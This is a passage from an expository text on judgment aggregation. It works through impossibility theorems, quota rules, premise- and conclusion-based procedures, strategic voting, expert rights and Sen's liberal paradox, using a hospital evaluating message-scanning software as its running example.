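- Systematicity: the collective answer on each proposition depends only on the evaluators' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If two approvals are enough to establish that the software is safe, two are enough to establish that it is private, and two votes are also enough to establish that the hospital may not use it.
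- Collective rationality: the collective judgement set is always complete and consistent. The hospital answers every question, and its answers fit its policy.

List and Pettit divide collective rationality into completeness, consistency and deductive closure. Their consistency condition only forbids accepting a proposition together with its negation. Deductive closure requires the group to accept whatever follows from its other answers. Together, the three conditions ensure consistency in the ordinary sense. Majority voting with an odd number of evaluators meets every condition except consistency in this ordinary sense.

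The proof is easiest to follow if the hospital leaves fairness aside for a moment and asks only whether the software is safe, whether it is private, and whether it is both. Suppose three evaluators answer like this:

| | Safe? | Private? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | yes | yes | yes |
| Second evaluator | yes | no | no |
| Third evaluator | no | yes | no |

The propositions "safe", "private" and "not both" have exactly two supporters each. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two evaluators support a proposition, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which proposition they support. The hospital must therefore accept all three or none.

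If the hospital accepts all three claims, it holds that the software is safe, that it is private, and that it isn't both. If the hospital accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites: the software is not safe, not private, and both safe and private. Either way the hospital contradicts itself, so no rule can meet all the conditions.

The argument extends to five, seven or any larger odd number of evaluators if we add them in pairs, with one member of each pair answering yes to everything and the other answering no to everything. Each pair gives one more supporter to "safe", "private" and "not both", so the three still have equal support. The proof is shorter for an even number of evaluators. If half of them answer yes to "both" and half answer no, that proposition and its negation have equal support. The hospital must then accept the proposition and its negation together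 or accept neither, and neither outcome is allowed.

The hospital's real agenda has three premises and doesn't contain the conjunction of any two, so it falls just outside the theorem as List and Pettit stated it. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005) proves a more general version that includes this agenda and drops the anonymity condition. Under the remaining conditions, the only possible rules are dictatorships, which always copy one evaluator's answers, and inverse dictatorships, which always reverse them.

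An inverse dictatorship can give the hospital contradictory answers. If the dictator judges the software unsafe but private and fair, and therefore not permissible, reversing those answers makes it safe, not private, not fair, and yet permissible. That leaves only dictatorships, which the anonymity condition rules out.

### A later theorem and the agendas it covers

Systematicity is a strong condition, so several researchers asked what would happen without its second half. The first half, independence, requires the collective answer on each proposition to depend only on the evaluators' answers to that proposition. Independence alone allows a different method for each question. For example, the hospital could require two votes to find the software private and three to find it safe.

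Dietrich and List keep universal domain, collective rationality and independence, and add a unanimity principle, under which the group accepts any proposition that every evaluator accepts. They prove that on certain agendas, only dictatorships meet these conditions. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is a special case of this result.

The theorem covers agendas with two properties. The first, minimal connectedness, requires the agenda to contain a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions, and a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when some even number of its members are negated. The second, path-connectedness, requires a chain of inferences from any proposition on the agenda to any other. Each inference may use other propositions on the agenda as extra assumptions if they are consistent with its premise and with the negation of its conclusion.

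Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, represent the same problem as a set of yes-or-no issues on which only some combinations of answers are feasible, as under the hospital's policy. Mongin calls this formulation the received one. Dietrich and List credit them with independently proving that, for three or more evaluators and a finite agenda, these two properties are necessary as well as sufficient, so an agenda that lacks either one allows some rule other than dictatorship.

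The hospital's agenda has the first property but not the second. "The hospital may use the software" implies "it is safe", and "it is safe" implies "the hospital may use it" if we also assume that it is private and fair. A yes can also lead to a no: if the software is safe and fair but not permissible, it isn't private. But no chain of inferences leads from a no to a yes. For example, finding that the software is unsafe never helps to show that it is private, fair or permissible.

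The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy appears to be mistaken in giving the court's agenda as an example where independence forces dictatorship. Dietrich and List say that their own example of the discursive dilemma, which has two premises and a conclusion, is not path-connected, and the court's agenda has the same structure. At least one rule other than dictatorship meets the required conditions, including independence, on that agenda.

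### The rule that survives at the hospital

Suppose the hospital uses a quota rule with a separate quota for each of the four questions. Under majority voting on the premises, each premise passes with two approvals out of three. In the profile where each evaluator objects on its own question, all three premises pass, so the conclusion must pass too. Nobody voted for the conclusion, so its quota would have to be zero. But with a quota of zero, the conclusion always passes, even when all three evaluators find the software unsafe, intrusive and unfair. Therefore, no quota on the conclusion works with a two-of-three quota on the premises.

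The same reasoning shows which quotas do work. Let the quotas on safety, privacy and fairness be a, b and c, and the quota on the conclusion be k. Each quota is 1, 2 or 3, so no answer is settled in advance.

First, k must be at least as large as a, b and c. Otherwise, if k evaluators answer yes to everything and the others answer no to everything, the conclusion passes while one of the premises fails.

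Second, the conclusion must pass whenever the premises do. If each premise only just reaches its quota, the evaluators have cast (3 − a) + (3 − b) + (3 − c) refusals on the premises. In the worst case, these refusals are spread across as many evaluators as possible, leaving a + b + c − 6 who accept all three premises, or zero if that is negative. Only these evaluators vote for the conclusion, so a + b + c − 6 must be at least k.

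Since k is at least a, the sum b + c is at least 6, so b and c are both 3. The same argument with b in place of a shows that a is 3. Then k must also be 3, so the hospital has to require unanimity for every positive answer.

Requiring unanimity avoids the contradiction. All three evaluators accept the conclusion exactly when all three accept every premise, so the collective answers always fit the policy. Unanimity is one example of a quota rule, which sets a threshold for acceptance that may differ from question to question. Dietrich and List (2007) prove which thresholds keep the results rational in *Judgment aggregation by quota rules*.

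Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, show that the hospital can't do better with a rule that isn't a quota rule unless it gives up one of two conditions. The first is that every consistent set of collective answers must be a possible result. The second is monotone independence, which requires independence and also that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it.

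On an agenda like the hospital's, the only rules that meet both conditions require unanimity within some fixed group of evaluators and ignore everyone else. Three evaluators can form seven such groups, so seven rules meet the conditions. Three are dictatorships, and three require two named evaluators to agree on every positive answer. The seventh requires all three evaluators to agree and is the only one that treats them equally.

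Nehring and Puppe's proof uses the same reasoning that explains why the majorities contradicted each other. A group of evaluators is winning for a proposition if its support is enough to get that proposition accepted. To prevent contradictions, at least one evaluator must belong to all the groups whenever we pick one winning group for each proposition in a minimally inconsistent set. Otherwise the groups could get every proposition in the set accepted without any evaluator having contradicted itself. Under unanimity, the only winning group for "safe", "private" or "fair" is the whole panel, while a single evaluator is enough for "not permissible". That evaluator is also on the panel, so it belongs to every group and the contradiction can't occur.

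### Policies for which even unanimity fails

Whether the unanimity rule works depends on the form of the hospital's policy. Nehring and Puppe prove that, when premises are logically independent, an agenda allows a rule other than dictatorship only if each conclusion, or its denial, simply joins premises or their denials with "and". If there are several conclusions, they must also use any premises they share in the same direction.

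Suppose the hospital relaxes its policy to allow the software if it is safe and either private or fair. The policy now permits the software under three of the eight combinations of premises and forbids it under the other five. Neither the conclusion nor its denial is a plain conjunction, so only dictatorships meet the two conditions.

Adding a second conclusion can have the same effect. The hospital might decide to invite the vendor to improve the software if it meets at least one of the three requirements. If each evaluator objects only on its own question, all three agree that the software meets at least one requirement. But under unanimity the hospital finds that the software is not safe, not private and not fair. It would then invite the vendor to improve the software for meeting at least one requirement, even though it has found that the software meets none.

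A group can also contradict all its members when a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. In Nehring and Puppe's example, a university department hires a candidate whose points for research and teaching add up to at least 10. Some members award 4 for research and 6 for teaching, and the others award 6 and 4, so everyone thinks the candidate qualifies. The department accepts only the points on which all its members agree, which are 4 for each criterion, so the total is 8 and the candidate doesn't qualify.

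### The cost of requiring unanimity

Under the unanimity rule, one evaluator can establish that the software is unfair, but it takes all three to establish that it is fair. In the profile with three separate objections, the hospital records that the software is unsafe, intrusive and unfair, although two of its three evaluators disagree with each of those findings. A vendor who reads the record would badly misunderstand what the panel thought.

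A single mistake can also block a permissible proposal. Suppose the evaluators make independent errors on every premise at the same rates as before, 10% for wrong refusals and 20% for wrong approvals. A permissible proposal now needs nine correct answers, three on each premise. It gets them with probability 0.9⁹, or 38.7%, so the hospital refuses 61.3% of the proposals it should approve. Majority votes on each premise would reduce that to 8.2%, as they did for the panel of nine specialists.

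Unanimity does protect strongly against bad proposals. The hospital approves software that violates only privacy when all three evaluators miss the violation and make no mistake about safety or fairness. The chance of that is 0.2³ × 0.9⁶, or about 0.4%, compared with 9.8% under majority votes on the premises. Unanimity may be worth its drawbacks for an irreversible decision, such as releasing patients' messages to the public, but it is hard to defend for software that the hospital can test on one ward and switch off.

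### Which condition is most open to doubt

List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" and anonymity "compelling", but consider systematicity more controversial. Systematicity requires treating every proposition alike, which has some appeal. If the hospital needs three votes to call the software private but only two to call it safe, someone should be able to explain why.

Still, there are often good reasons to treat propositions differently. A presumption against new uses of patients' messages is a reason to require more support for "safe" than for "unsafe". Premises and conclusions also play different parts in reasoning. List and Pettit suggest a weaker version of systematicity, which could require equal treatment only for propositions of the same logical form. But this change alone helps very little on the hospital's agenda, because the quota argument already allowed different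 quotas for different questions and still ruled out everything except unanimity.

Independence is therefore the more important condition. Nehring and Puppe defend it partly as a protection against strategic voting. Suppose the hospital votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, and each evaluator objects only on their own question. All three premises pass, so the hospital approves the software. The privacy evaluator wants the software refused and can bring this about by falsely answering that it is unfair. Fairness then fails by two votes to one, and the hospital refuses the software.

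Under monotone independence, a false answer on fairness affects only the collective answer on fairness, and can only move it away from what the evaluator believes. Lying therefore never helps an evaluator who wants the collective answers to be as close as possible to its own, meaning that it always prefers a result that keeps every existing agreement and adds another. An evaluator who cares only about the final decision may not have such preferences. The hospital's evaluators may well care mostly about that decision, which weakens this defence against lying.

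The case against independence is that it makes the hospital ignore relevant information. An evaluator who accepts the policy derives its answer on the conclusion from its answers on the premises. A yes on the conclusion reveals all three of those answers, but a no is compatible with seven combinations. If the hospital looks only at the three refusals, it can't tell whether its evaluators all found the same serious fault or each found a different one that the other two had considered and rejected. A sensible person making the decision would want to know which had happened.

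This objection is much stronger for the conclusion than for the premises. Safety, privacy and fairness are logically independent, so it is reasonable to settle each by looking only at the answers to that question. The hospital could keep independence for the premises and drop it for the conclusion, which it would derive from them. But in the case where each evaluator has a different objection, the hospital would approve software that all of them believe it must not use.

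## Procedures that keep the collective judgement consistent

The hospital can avoid contradictions without requiring unanimity if it gives up independence, so that votes on one question can affect its answer to another. Several procedures do this, and when each evaluator objects only on its own question, some of these procedures lead the hospital to permit the scanning software and others to refuse it.

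### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, so it permits the software even though all three evaluators would refuse it. In the conclusion-based procedure, the evaluators consider the premises privately and vote only on whether the hospital may use the software. All three vote no, so the hospital refuses.

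The conclusion-based procedure gives the hospital a decision but no reason for it. If the vendor asks what to fix, the hospital can only pass on three complaints, and two of its evaluators reject each one. The premise-based procedure produces a full set of findings, which the hospital can also apply to the next vendor with a similar product.

The premise-based result also depends on how the hospital divides up its questions. Suppose it asks whether the software is "safe and private" as one question and whether it is fair as another. The safety and privacy evaluators both answer no to the combined question, which fails by two votes to one, so the hospital refuses the software even though its policy and the evaluators' views have not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this logical agenda manipulation. A hospital can guard against it by writing down its questions before any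 proposal arrives.

### Voting in sequence

In a sequential procedure, the hospital puts the questions to a vote one at a time, and each answer must be consistent with the earlier ones. If it votes on the three premises first, the conclusion has to be yes. If it votes on the conclusion first, the evaluators unanimously vote no. They then find the software safe and private, each by two votes to one. To stay consistent with its policy, the hospital then has to record the software as unfair, although two of its three evaluators think it is fair.

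The four questions can come in 24 orders. In the six that put the conclusion last, the hospital permits the software. In the other 18 it refuses, and the official reason is whichever premise comes last, so each premise is the reason in six orders. Whoever sets the order can choose both the decision and the official reason without casting a vote. A sequence makes sense when the hospital has already acted on its earlier answers and can't easily reverse them. Otherwise the official reason just reflects the order in which the questions happened to be scheduled.

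### Choosing the nearest consistent answers

Distance-based rules treat all the questions together. The hospital lists every set of answers that fits its policy, counts how many of the evaluators' answers each set contradicts, and picks the set with the smallest total. Such rules come from belief merging, and Gabriella Pigozzi applied them to judgement aggregation in 2006.

Eight sets of answers fit the hospital's policy. If the hospital permits the software, it contradicts each evaluator on two questions, the premise that evaluator rejected and the conclusion. If it adopts the safety evaluator's answers, it agrees with that evaluator on everything and contradicts each of the other two on two questions.

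| Collective answers | Disagreements with each evaluator | Total | Largest | Gap between largest and smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, permit | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| One fault, refuse (three sets) | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two faults, refuse (three sets) | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Three faults, refuse | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The smallest total is 4, so the hospital refuses the software. Three sets of answers have that total, one from each evaluator, so the rule doesn't determine which fault to record. The hospital needs a tie-breaker, and any tie-breaker that names a single fault favours one evaluator's complaint over the other two.

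This rule agrees with majority voting whenever the majority answers are consistent. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2015), in *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, call this property very natural, since there is little reason to depart from a simple majority when no paradox has occurred.

When the majority answers do conflict, the rule falls between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger prove in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* that it accepts the conclusion exactly when, for every premise, the votes for that premise plus the votes for the conclusion exceed the number of evaluators. In their example, three of seven judges accept both premises of a contract case, two reject only the first, and two reject only the second. Each premise has five votes and the conclusion has three, which adds up to more than seven, so the court finds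 the defendant liable although four of its judges disagree. At the hospital, the conclusion has no votes, and no premise can have more votes than there are evaluators, so the total can't exceed the number of evaluators. On this agenda, the rule therefore never permits something that every evaluator refuses.

With only three evaluators, the rule often fails to decide. In 36 of the 42 profiles whose majority answers contradict the policy, exactly one evaluator accepts everything, and permitting ties with refusing. In the other 6, each evaluator has a different objection, and the rule refuses.

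Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that counting disagreements in this way counts some of them twice. If the hospital permits the software, it disagrees with the safety evaluator about safety, and the disagreement about the conclusion follows from that. They propose counting the fewest logically coherent changes needed to turn one set of answers into the other. By that measure, permitting the software is one change away from each evaluator's answers, for a total of 3. Adopting one evaluator's answers still gives a total of 4, so the hospital would permit the software.

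The decision therefore depends on how much a disagreement about the conclusion should count. Hartmann and colleagues give it an adjustable weight t and count each disagreement about a premise as 1. A weight of zero reproduces the premise-based decision, a weight of one gives the ordinary distance-based rule, and very large weights approach the conclusion-based decision. For the hospital, the total disagreement is 3 + 3t for permitting and 4 for refusing for a single fault, so the rule permits when t is below 1/3 and refuses when it is above. Duddy and Piggins have a good case for a low weight here, because an evaluator who accepts the policy adds no information by also stating the conclusion.

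### Protecting the most dissatisfied evaluator

A rule that minimises total disagreement can produce a result that one evaluator disagrees with on every question. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two alternatives. One picks the consistent answers that minimise the largest disagreement with any evaluator. The other picks those that minimise the gap between the most and least satisfied evaluators. The paper proves that no rule can always do both.

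Neither procedure helps the hospital much. The first leaves five sets of answers whose largest disagreement with any evaluator is 2, one for permitting the software and four for refusing it. The second narrows these to two, one for permitting the software as faultless and one for refusing it as unsafe, intrusive and unfair. Both sets treat the evaluators equally, since each set contradicts every evaluator twice.

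Egalitarian rules can also override a very large majority. Suppose a hundred evaluators find the software safe, private and fair, and one finds it none of these. If the hospital accepts the majority's answers, it disagrees with the lone evaluator on all four questions. If it finds exactly one fault and refuses the software, it disagrees with every evaluator on two questions. Both egalitarian rules choose the second option, so the hospital refuses the software for a fault that only one of its 101 evaluators finds.

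Botan and colleagues suggest such rules for moral choices because a majority can otherwise cancel out a minority's views. This is a good reason when the voters must live with the result, as in their example of colleagues choosing paintings for a shared office. It is much weaker for the hospital, whose evaluators are there to find out whether the software harms patients, because spreading disappointment evenly among the evaluators does not help patients.

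### Which procedure is right more often

If the premises have correct answers, the hospital can compare how often each procedure finds them. Suppose three evaluators are each right about any one premise 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of them is then right about any one premise 78.4% of the time. The premise-based procedure accepts a permissible proposal only if the majority is right about all three premises, which has probability 0.784³, or 48%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each evaluator accepts that proposal with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, so a majority accepts it only 27% of the time.

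If the proposal has one fault, the ranking reverses:

| Procedure, three evaluators | Permissible proposal approved | Proposal with one fault refused |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 48% | 87% |
| Distance-based, coin toss if permitting and refusing tie | 37% | 91% |
| Conclusion-based | 27% | 94% |

The conclusion-based procedure is harder to satisfy, because an evaluator who doubts any premise votes no. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad, and every impermissible proposal has one fault, the premise-based procedure makes fewer mistakes when more than about 26% of proposals are permissible. If half are permissible, the conclusion-based procedure is better only when a wrong approval is at least 2.8 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

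This fits a result of Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Hartmann and colleagues report for policies with two premises. The premise-based procedure is always better at getting the premises and the conclusion all correct, but the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes better at getting the conclusion correct, whether or not the premises are. A hospital that only needs to know whether to switch the software on may reasonably care just about the conclusion, but one that has to tell a vendor what to repair needs the premises to be correct too.

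Adding evaluators widens the difference. With nine evaluators of the same quality, the premise-based procedure approves 73% of permissible proposals, but the conclusion-based procedure approves only 16%. Each evaluator accepts a permissible proposal only 34.3% of the time, so a larger group voting on the conclusion is more likely to reject it. For two premises, Hartmann and colleagues prove that very large groups reach the right conclusion if individual accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is 50% for the premise-based procedure, 61.8% for the distance-based rule and 70.7% for the conclusion-based procedure. For the hospital's three premises, the same reasoning gives thresholds of 50%, 68.2% and 79.4%.

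Hartmann and colleagues calculated that in smaller groups the procedures hardly differed when each evaluator was right about 80% of the time. When evaluators were only slightly better than chance and most proposals were impermissible, the premise-based procedure did worst, because a majority of a small group can easily accept a false premise by luck. They therefore favour the premise-based procedure for large groups and see a case for the distance-based rule in small panels whose competence is in doubt.

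None of these procedures uses all the information in the votes. Suppose that before the vote the hospital thinks each premise is as likely to be true as false. One yes and one no from equally reliable evaluators cancel out, so after a vote of two to one, each premise is 70% likely to be true. The probability that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 34%. The hospital should then refuse the software unless a wrong refusal is at least about twice as bad as a wrong approval. The premise-based procedure permits the software because it treats each 70% as a certain yes before combining them.

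Hartmann and colleagues show that a calculation of this kind, which updates prior probabilities on the votes and weighs how bad each mistake would be, is the best possible procedure under their assumptions. It uses only the number of votes on each premise, because the votes on the conclusion add no further information. The narrow margins on the premises are therefore already a reason to reject the software, and the three refusals don't add another. If each evaluator knows its own subject best, the case for refusing is stronger, because every objection comes from the relevant specialist.

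The drawback is that the hospital has to know how accurate its evaluators are and how often each premise holds. A bad estimate can produce absurd results. If the hospital wrongly believes that its evaluators are guessing at random, it will ignore them even when they unanimously approve everything. But it can apply a simpler lesson from the calculation without estimating anything, by treating a set of narrow majorities as a reason to gather more evidence before it permits the software.

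### Misreporting to get the right result

All these figures depend on evaluators answering honestly, but under the premise-based procedure one evaluator can get the software refused by lying about a premise outside its own field. If the safety evaluator does this by falsely answering that the software isn't private, the hospital will record that the software is safe but violates privacy. The vendor will then spend its money on privacy instead of fixing the safety problem.

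Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, distinguish two kinds of evaluator. A reason-oriented evaluator wants the hospital's findings on the premises to match its own, so it has no reason to lie. An outcome-oriented evaluator cares only about the conclusion. Dietrich and List show that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof (nobody can gain by lying) only when the evaluators are reason-oriented.

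They also show that for outcome-oriented evaluators, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures produce the same collective judgements in equilibrium, where no evaluator can gain by changing only their own answers. An evaluator who wants the hospital to refuse has no better strategy than answering no on every premise, and one who wants approval has no better strategy than answering yes on every premise. If they all do this, each premise gets exactly as many votes as the conclusion would have received in a direct vote. The hospital's recorded findings on safety, privacy and fairness then reflect only whether the evaluators wanted approval.

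The conclusion-based procedure is less vulnerable to manipulation, because an evaluator who wants a refusal simply votes for one. In the 2005 working-paper version, Dietrich and List described conclusion-based voting as strategy-proof but noted that it leaves the collective judgement incomplete. Their more general theorem resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that, in elections with three or more possible winners, every voting rule that always picks a single winner is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

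Evaluators can manipulate distance-based rules too. Suppose one evaluator accepts everything, a second objects only to safety and a third objects only to privacy. The result is a three-way tie between permitting the software, refusing it on safety grounds and refusing it on privacy grounds. The second evaluator can break the tie by pretending to object to everything, and the hospital then refuses the software on privacy grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cruder measure does prevent manipulation. It treats any two different sets of answers as equally far apart, so the hospital adopts whichever complete set the most evaluators submitted. When each evaluator has a different objection, this measure also produces a three-way tie.

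Botan and colleagues prove that neither of their egalitarian rules is strategy-proof. The rule that minimises the largest disagreement, unlike the one that minimises the gap, still ensures that nobody gains by abstaining or by reversing every answer.

How much this matters depends on how easy lies are to detect. An evaluator who reports a privacy violation should have to describe it, which would be difficult for a safety specialist with no evidence about data handling. A hospital that accepts bare yes-or-no answers on the premises makes lying easier. Requiring evidence works less well for a question like whether an inequality is tolerable, because nobody can prove that an evaluator's stated opinion is insincere.

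### Combining moral testimony with a logic solver

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (*Are You the A-hole?*, 2026) tried a related method on everyday arguments from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's official verdict is the one in the most upvoted comment. The researchers wanted a verdict that reflected the reasons in all the comments, so they selected 600 posts on which commenters strongly disagreed.

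For each comment, the language model GPT-5.1 answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the poster caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also scored the quality of the comment's reasoning. Better-reasoned comments got more weight, on a scale from 2 to 50, so one comment could count as much as 25 others. A logic solver, a program that searches for answers satisfying a set of conditions, then looked for the four collective answers that contradicted the least total weight of testimony. A fixed rule turned those answers into a verdict. For example, a poster who caused harm intentionally was judged to be in the wrong, and one who caused no harm was cleared.

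This method works as a premise-based procedure, although it looks distance-based. Munir and colleagues gave the solver no conditions connecting the four questions, so it could settle each one separately by adding up the weights on either side. The rule then derived the conclusion from those answers. The method can therefore produce the same conflict that arose at the hospital. Suppose three comments have equal weight. One says the poster caused harm intentionally, one says the poster caused harm by accident and then apologized, and one says the poster acted deliberately but harmed nobody. Two comments report harm and two report intent, so the method returns a verdict of blame, which only the first comment supports.

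The method's verdict differed from the forum's on 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%. In most of these cases, the verdict changed from clearing the poster to blaming them. Each forum verdict came from a single popular comment, and the researchers chose the posts for being controversial, so the 62% doesn't show how often weighing reasons would overturn an ordinary majority of commenters. The shift towards blame may also come from the fixed rule, which treats all intentional harm alike and has no separate question about provocation.

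The researchers compared the method's verdicts on 50 of the posts with those of human reviewers who saw neither the forum's verdict nor the solver's answers, and found 86% agreement. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The result is still evidence that the method matches these reviewers better than the top comment does. If the 50 posts were typical of the 600, the reviewers agreed with the forum's verdict on at most 52% of them.

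But the agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were morally correct, and Munir and colleagues present it only as a consistency check. They acknowledge that the reviewers were a small and fairly similar group, with one review per post, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would have agreed. The agreement also doesn't show that the weights or the solver helped, since the reviewers might have agreed just as often with a plain majority of the comments. A hospital that wanted to copy the method would need to run that comparison first, and also check the language model's reading of each report. When people checked 400 of the comments, they accepted the model's reading of 81%, and in 7% the model had made a mistake about what the poster did.

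### Which procedure people prefer

Jean-François Bonnefon tested whether people have a settled view about which procedure is right. In the first experiment, reported in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), 1,092 people read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new job. In one version, the job required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both.

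The share of participants who strictly preferred voting on each criterion ranged from 35% to 52%, depending on the version of the story. It was higher when everybody wanted the job than when nobody did, and slightly higher when few people could be expected to meet both criteria. Most participants found a single vote on the conclusion simpler, and that had by far the largest effect on which procedure they preferred.

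In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) then gave 260 new participants two versions of the same pattern of votes. The decision that follows from voting on each criterion was chosen by 61% when the question was whether an employee was "competent and motivated", and by 45% when it was whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated". In a further experiment with 244 people, the employee needed to have only one of the two qualities, and 57% followed the vote on the conclusion when the wording was positive, compared with 44% when it was negative. In all four cases, the majority chose the procedure that favoured the employee.

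These participants judged imaginary committees and always saw the positive version first, so the experiments can't show exactly what a hospital's evaluators would do. They also don't show which procedure is more accurate. But they suggest that people who see the votes before they choose a procedure tend to choose the one that gives the result they like. A hospital should therefore choose its procedure before it collects any verdicts, and keep to it even when the result is unwelcome.

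## Giving each specialist the final say on its own question

The hospital appointed specialists because they know their subjects better than others do, so it could let each one settle its own question and permit the software if all three answers are yes. Each evaluator then has an expert right, meaning that its answer to one question, yes or no, becomes the hospital's answer.

Letting each specialist decide its own question saves time, because three specialists make only three judgements and can work in parallel, whereas a panel that votes on every premise makes nine. It also makes the evaluators easier to hold to account, because if the software leaks messages, for example, the hospital knows whose review to reopen.

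Expert rights can also improve accuracy. List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, calls this kind of procedure a distributed premise-based procedure, because different people judge different premises. Specialising can make each person more accurate, but fewer people judge each question, so fewer mistakes cancel out. Suppose 51 evaluators are each right 60% of the time about any of three premises. Dividing them into three teams of 17, one for each premise, improves the result if specialising raises their individual accuracy above 66.8%. If they start at 75%, specialists have to reach 87.8%.

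At the hospital, each team is a single evaluator, who must be right more than 78.4% of the time to beat a majority vote of three evaluators who are each right 70% of the time. If each specialist is right 90% of the time, the hospital gets all three premises right 73% of the time, compared with 48% with majority votes.

### When everyone objects to somebody else's answer

Suppose the evaluators have opinions about each other's questions as well as their own:

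| | Safe? | Private? | Fair? | May the hospital use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | yes | no | yes | no |
| Privacy evaluator | yes | yes | no | no |
| Justice evaluator | no | yes | yes | no |
| Result under expert rights | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the three specialists clears the software on its own question, so the hospital permits it, even though all three think the hospital must not use it.

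Majority votes on the premises would permit the software whether each evaluator objected on its own question or on a colleague's. Under expert rights, the hospital refuses the software in the first case and permits it in the second. That difference is sensible if specialists are much better judges of their own questions than their colleagues are.

The conflict doesn't require an unusual combination of answers. In 64 of the 512 possible profiles, every specialist clears its own question, and in 27 of those 64, all three evaluators reject the conclusion. List also points out that the result can depend on which evaluator is the specialist on each premise. There are six ways to give each evaluator one question to settle. With the answers in the table, two of them lead the hospital to permit the software and four lead it to refuse.

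### Dietrich and List's theorem

A cleverer way of combining the answers can't remove this conflict. Dietrich and List (2008), in *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation*, prove that on a connected agenda no aggregation rule can do all of the following:

- accept every profile of complete and consistent answers (universal domain)
- always return consistent collective answers
- give at least two evaluators an expert right over at least one question each
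- accept every proposition that all the evaluators accept (the unanimity principle).

An agenda is connected if every two propositions on it are conditionally dependent. Two propositions are conditionally dependent if we can choose an answer to each, yes or no, and find a set of other propositions on the agenda that is consistent with each answer alone but not with both together. This set may be empty.

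The hospital's agenda passes the test. For "safe" and "private", let Y contain "fair" and "not permissible". The software could be fair, not permissible and either safe or private, but the hospital's policy rules out its being all four. The same argument works for any other two premises. For a premise and the conclusion, Y can be empty, because "not safe" and "permissible" already contradict each other.

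The proof uses this Y to build a profile. Suppose the safety evaluator has the final say on safety and the privacy evaluator on privacy. The safety evaluator answers "safe, not private, fair, not permissible". The privacy evaluator answers "not safe, private, fair, not permissible", and the justice evaluator gives the same answers as one of them. The hospital must accept "safe" and "private" because of the expert rights, and "fair" and "not permissible" because of the unanimity principle. Together, these four answers contradict its policy. The same construction works on any connected agenda if the two experts each accept a different one of the conflicting answers and everyone accepts Y.

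The theorem doesn't assume independence, so it still applies if the hospital lets votes on one question affect its answer to another. It also applies if the hospital leaves some questions unanswered, because it requires the collective answers only to be consistent, not complete. Replacing each specialist with a team doesn't help either. Dietrich and List prove the same result for two teams with no members in common, even if a team's answer binds the hospital only when all its members agree.

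A single expert right is compatible with both consistency and unanimity. The hospital could let the safety evaluator decide the safety question, then adopt the full judgement set of any evaluator who agrees with that decision. The collective answers would be consistent because one evaluator holds them all, and they would include everything on which the panel agrees.

In *Consistent rights on property spaces*, Kretz (2021) treats respect for unanimity as a right of the whole group. On that view, the conflict at the hospital is between two specialists' rights and the panel's right.

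### Sen's liberal paradox and its relatives

This theorem descends from a result about personal freedom that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. In his example, two people called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

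Suppose society lets Lewd and Prude each decide whether to read the book himself. Lewd's right then requires society to rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and Prude's right requires it to rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so respecting their unanimous preference makes the ranking circular. Dietrich and List derive Sen's result from their own by treating a ranking as a set of connected yes-or-no answers.

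Herzberg (2014), in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?*, proves that a version of the conflict remains in probabilistic opinion pooling, in which a group combines its members' probabilities into one set. Suppose each of the hospital's specialists is 95% sure that the software passes on the specialist's own question but only 10% sure that it passes on a colleague's, and so puts the chance that the software is permissible at 10%. If the hospital adopts each specialist's 95%, the chance that at least one premise fails is at most 15%. The hospital must then consider the software at least 85% likely to be permissible, although every specialist puts it at 10%. Herzberg published a correction to the later journal version in 2021, so readers who need the exact theorem should consult both.

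*A paradox of expert rights in abstract argumentation* (Li 2018) finds a similar conflict when a group decides which arguments defeat which. Suppose everyone agrees that argument B attacks argument C. One expert rules that A attacks B, and another rules that C attacks A. Each expert's own view is coherent because neither accepts the other's ruling. Together, the three attacks form a loop. If the group accepts A, it must reject B and so accept C, which means rejecting A. Rejecting A leads back to accepting it in the same way.

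Li's result requires the group to accept or reject every argument. If the group could leave arguments undecided, it could leave all three arguments in the loop undecided. The general proof also requires the group to respect unanimous views about which arguments defend others from attack, as well as about which arguments attack which. Li leaves open whether the result follows from Dietrich and List's theorem.

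### The power to pass and the power to block

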